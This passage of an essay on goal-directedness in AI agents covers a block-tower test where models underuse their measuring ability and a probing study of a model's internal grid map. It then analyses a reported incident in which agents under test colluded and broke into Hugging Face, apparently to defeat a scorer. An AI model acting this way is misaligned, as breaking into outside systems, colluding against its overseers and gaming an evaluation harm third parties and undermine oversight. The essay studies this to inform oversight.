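Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Random choices give towers averaging 15 centimetres. Given how accurately the model can measure blocks, it should average 17.5, but it averages 17. It therefore gains 2 of a possible 2.5 centimetres over random choice, a score of 0.8. A model that measured less accurately could still score 1 if its towers were as tall, on average, as its measurements allowed.

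The blocks were simulated, and each measurement of a block contained a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. Averaging 16 measurements of a 10-centimetre block reduces the typical error from 1 centimetre to a quarter of a centimetre. To test how well a model could measure, the researchers first gave it a single block and asked only for its height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program changed a fifth of the model's actions at random and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

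Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured five blocks once each. Its output included a statement that it should probably take more measurements, but it built the towers without them, and the towers were poor. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres, a difference far too small to show which block was taller.

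Most of the models did not fully use their abilities in at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model and not just the task. In a separate test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and models with higher scores tended to rebuild more of it, except for the Gemini models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what it could have built.

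Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are out of date. The explanation for them is also uncertain. A model might stop measuring because its developers trained it to finish quickly, in which case it is balancing the goal in the prompt against another one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare it to the way people and animals save energy. They also assume that any extra difficulty in the larger task comes from the effort it takes. But a low score wouldn't show that a model has no goal, since a student who skips the last exercise may still want to pass.

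### A map inside the network

The table machine could get a perfect score for effort on its grid, so scores like these can't establish striving in the middle sense. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combined behavioural tests with a look inside the network. It had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids written as text, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and had different numbers of walls.

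The model did worse on larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change its performance. This is evidence against the model following a simple rule like the reflex machine's, which would fail when the goal moved to the bottom left. The model also fetched a key and unlocked a door in every run where reaching the goal required it. When there was no door, and so no use for the key, it still picked the key up in 17 per cent of runs. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

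They next trained a classifier to predict what was on each square from the network's activations. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. The researchers treated these predictions as the model's own map. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were correct on the map, so the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map.

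This evidence is suggestive but not strong. About 87 per cent of the model's moves fitted the real grid, slightly more than fitted the decoded map, so the classifier had missed some of what the network was using. Some mistakes would also have fitted the decoded map by chance. A second classifier was used to look for plans. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, this classifier predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

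Editing the activations is a better test of whether the map guides the model, but the researchers could change the model's choices only by editing every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the model gave its move. Replacing everything the network has computed about the grid comes close to giving it a different grid, so the test doesn't show which internal state, if any, represents the goal and selects the route. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the maze network, which researchers could redirect by changing a single number.

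### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying records of what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

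The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each had to exploit a particular weakness in a program. In some of the tasks, the weakness couldn't be exploited. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in the break-in.

METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal solutions. The agents had already worked out answers that the test would accept, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached by the wrong method. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. The Decoder's earlier article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described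 the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions.

Attributing a particular goal and a particular false belief to the agents explains more than saying "they wanted to cheat", a convenient description that fits both accounts. Agents that only wanted acceptable answers would have had little reason to keep working once they had them. Continuing made sense if they wanted to get past a scorer that they wrongly believed would check their methods. McCarthy used the same kind of reasoning when he asked which of his thermostats was mistaken.

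The direct evidence for the motive is less clear. AI systems labelled the reasons that 100 agents wrote down when they joined the attack. Of these agents, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, but 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The AI systems judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. METR notes that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that its staff didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

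An agent's written reasoning influences its behaviour as well as describing it, because the network reads it before producing the next step, but it may still be misleading. Many of the agents had no clear idea how the break-in would help them. A quarter of the 100 had received an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Perhaps some agents joined because the messages around them were all about Hugging Face, and would have written down whatever reason they found in those messages.

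Researchers could test these explanations by rerunning such agents in a sealed simulation and changing one thing at a time:

- They could tell the agents, truthfully, that nothing will check their methods. If the agents wanted to get past the scorer, they should submit their answers and lose interest in the break-in.
- They could let the agents learn that the target holds solutions but nothing about the scorer. Agents that mainly wanted information about the scorer should look elsewhere.
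- They could remove the messages from other agents. If an agent was only following the crowd, it should stop.
- They could rewrite the sentences about the scorer in an agent's reasoning and let it continue. If it carried on as before, those sentences were not guiding it.
- They could look inside the network for a state that represents the scorer's supposed check, and see whether editing it changes what the agent does.

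If the agents' behaviour followed the scorer through all these changes, the motive would be a difference-making cause in List and Menzies's sense, not just a useful summary of the records. METR could not run such experiments because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved, even from its own researchers. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

One episode in the records does resemble such an experiment. An agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. When the agents it had sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

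It is also unclear which layer the motive came from. The prompt set the task and limited the agents to the specified weakness, so it was not a request to attack anyone. The wish to pass may have come from the prompt, from training that rewarded passing, or from both. But a wish to pass does not explain why some agents ran experiments to give the others information, even though the experiments were likely to make the agents running them fail. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might be the reason. Alternatively, the goal of defeating the scorer might belong partly to the group, as a company can have a goal that most of its directors don't share.

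### What an overseer needs to know

An engineer at Hugging Face who wanted to stop the attack didn't need to know whether success mattered to the agents. An agent that strives even in the weak sense is likely to look for another way in when someone blocks the first, so an engineer who expects this will withdraw all of its access instead of closing one gap.

Knowing that an agent strives in the middle sense is more useful, because an overseer can then tell what to change. If the agents were acting on a false belief about the scorer, correcting the belief or removing the impossible tasks might have prevented the attack. If they were following one another, separating them would have mattered more. An overseer who knew only that the agents were persistent could not choose between these measures.

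Whether agents strive in the strong sense matters for other questions, such as whether people can wrong them by shutting them down. Feelings could make an agent more persistent or lead it to protect itself. But an overseer could detect those effects in the agent's behaviour, or in the internal states that produce that behaviour, without knowing whether the agent felt anything.

Overseers still can't assume that a goal they identify in one setting will guide the agent in another. Trhlik and colleagues warn that a safety test under one framing gives limited assurance under another, and the Hugging Face case suggests that overseers should separately test how agents handle impossible tasks. An agent that completes a hundred ordinary tasks without breaking a rule may value the rule, or may never have needed to break it to succeed. A task that it can complete only by breaking the rule would help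 to distinguish the two.
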